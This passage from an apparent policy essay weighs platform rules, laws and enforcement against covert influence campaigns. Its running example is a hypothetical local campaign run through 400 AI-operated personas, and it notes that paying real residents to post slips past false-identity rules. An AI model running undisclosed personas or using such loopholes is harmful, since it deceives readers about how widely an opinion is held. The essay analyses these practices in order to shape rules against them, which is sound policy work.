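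Being domestic helps a sponsor more under the law than under platform rules. A local landowner would face no charge of foreign interference in Britain and would not have to register as a foreign agent in the United States. American campaign-finance rules might require the landowner to report spending on a referendum, but they might not cover a campaign aimed at a council. Meta would treat the landowner's 400 personas the same way as a government's.

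Paying real residents is the best way around rules on false identity. Each account belongs to the person it names, so the activity isn't coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) as Meta now defines it. X bans buying accounts and paying people for likes or reposts, but doesn't clearly ban paying someone to write an honest opinion. TikTok's ban on paid political content does cover this, but it is hard to enforce. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation found TikTok influencers promoting the messages of political groups with which they had clear paid relationships.

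American authorities have pursued one operation of this type through its funding. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with conspiring to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act and to launder money. It alleged that they had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known American commentators. The commentators were real, and prosecutors did not need to show that their videos contained lies.

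Labelling each AI account with its sponsor would remove the central deception, since readers would be unlikely to mistake 400 profiles marked "automated account run for North Harbour" for widespread local opinion. Labelling them only "AI" would achieve less, because readers still wouldn't know that one sponsor runs them all. The number of accounts would also be a problem on platforms that limit them. Reddit, for example, allows a single labelled app to post but doesn't allow AI to create hundreds of accounts.

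Rules should protect the advocacy group. Suppose 300 members of a fishing association have an agent draft posts about the port, then read them and publish them under their own names. The posts are coordinated and one-sided, but each expresses a real person's opinion. Anthropic's policy may allow this, while OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and lobbying could forbid it. If the members let the agent post and reply without reading anything, X would require labels and approval, and the EU's exemption for reviewed text would no longer apply. The posts themselves would not show when the members had stopped reading them.

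### Hidden coordination or free association?

Supporters of rules against hidden coordination argue that such rules don't restrict opinions. A person could still oppose the port, as long as they didn't pretend to be 400 opponents. Rules about content would either miss the port campaign or require someone to decide which true facts a resident must mention.

Critics answer that organisers often have good reasons to hide. Read literally, TikTok's ban on secret coordination could cover residents who plan their posts in a private chat because they fear the port's developer. Detection also produces false positives, especially among activists. People who lose their accounts may never see the evidence against them, because revealing it could expose other users' data or help those running real influence campaigns avoid detection.

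The history of these rules partly supports the critics. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) that there were grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits* describes how platforms rapidly added rules about coordinated groups under pressure from the pandemic and the 2020 US election. Facebook then extended enforcement to authentic accounts. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that the company shut down much of Querdenken, a German network that opposed pandemic restrictions, under a policy for groups that did not break its rules on inauthenticity.

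Defenders of such rules can reply that the abuse comes from punishing coordination by itself. A rule that applied only to accounts with both invented identities and common control would spare the private chat, the fishing association and a dissident with one pseudonym. It would also miss the 400 paid residents, and critics would have to accept that gap to protect real people who organise.

The two sides disagree more sharply about identity checks. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants to confirm that there is "a person behind the account, not who that person is", as Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes him. But Reddit is challenging Australia's minimum age for social media in court, arguing partly that the law forces adults through "intrusive and potentially insecure" verification. An early draft of California's bot law would have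 made platforms investigate reported accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in 2018 that this could force people to prove they were human, and the legislature removed the requirement.

American courts have also limited what states can demand from platforms. California's law AB 587 required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories of content, including foreign political interference. Reddit reported in 2023 that its terms did not define foreign political interference. TikTok left disclosures about these categories out of its 2026 report, citing a 2024 appeals court decision that requiring them was unconstitutional. States may therefore struggle to make platforms explain even how they define covert campaigns.

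The case is strongest for a narrow ban on running false personas from one source, because it targets what makes the port campaign deceptive and leaves ordinary anonymity alone. Requiring sponsor disclosure would also help when someone pays for a campaign. Banning secret coordination by itself, or making every speaker verify an identity, would burden honest users much more.

### Enforcement so far

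Platforms enforce their rules on a very large scale, mostly against spam. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam, an average of 2.2 million a day. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (PPC Land, 2026). We can learn little about slow campaigns from these totals. If X had caught all 400 port personas in 2024, they would have made up one in every two million suspensions.

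The European Commission has begun enforcing the Digital Services Act against platforms, but not in a case like the port. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. Days later, *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024) defended the company's work against influence operations, and the Commission then opened an investigation into how TikTok had managed election risks. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers' data access.

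In February 2025 the US attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the foreign-agent law to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Foreign agents must still register, but a foreign harbour's undisclosed publicity campaign would now be unlikely to lead to criminal charges. The EU's disclosure duty for AI text had applied for only four months by December 2026, so it has little enforcement record.
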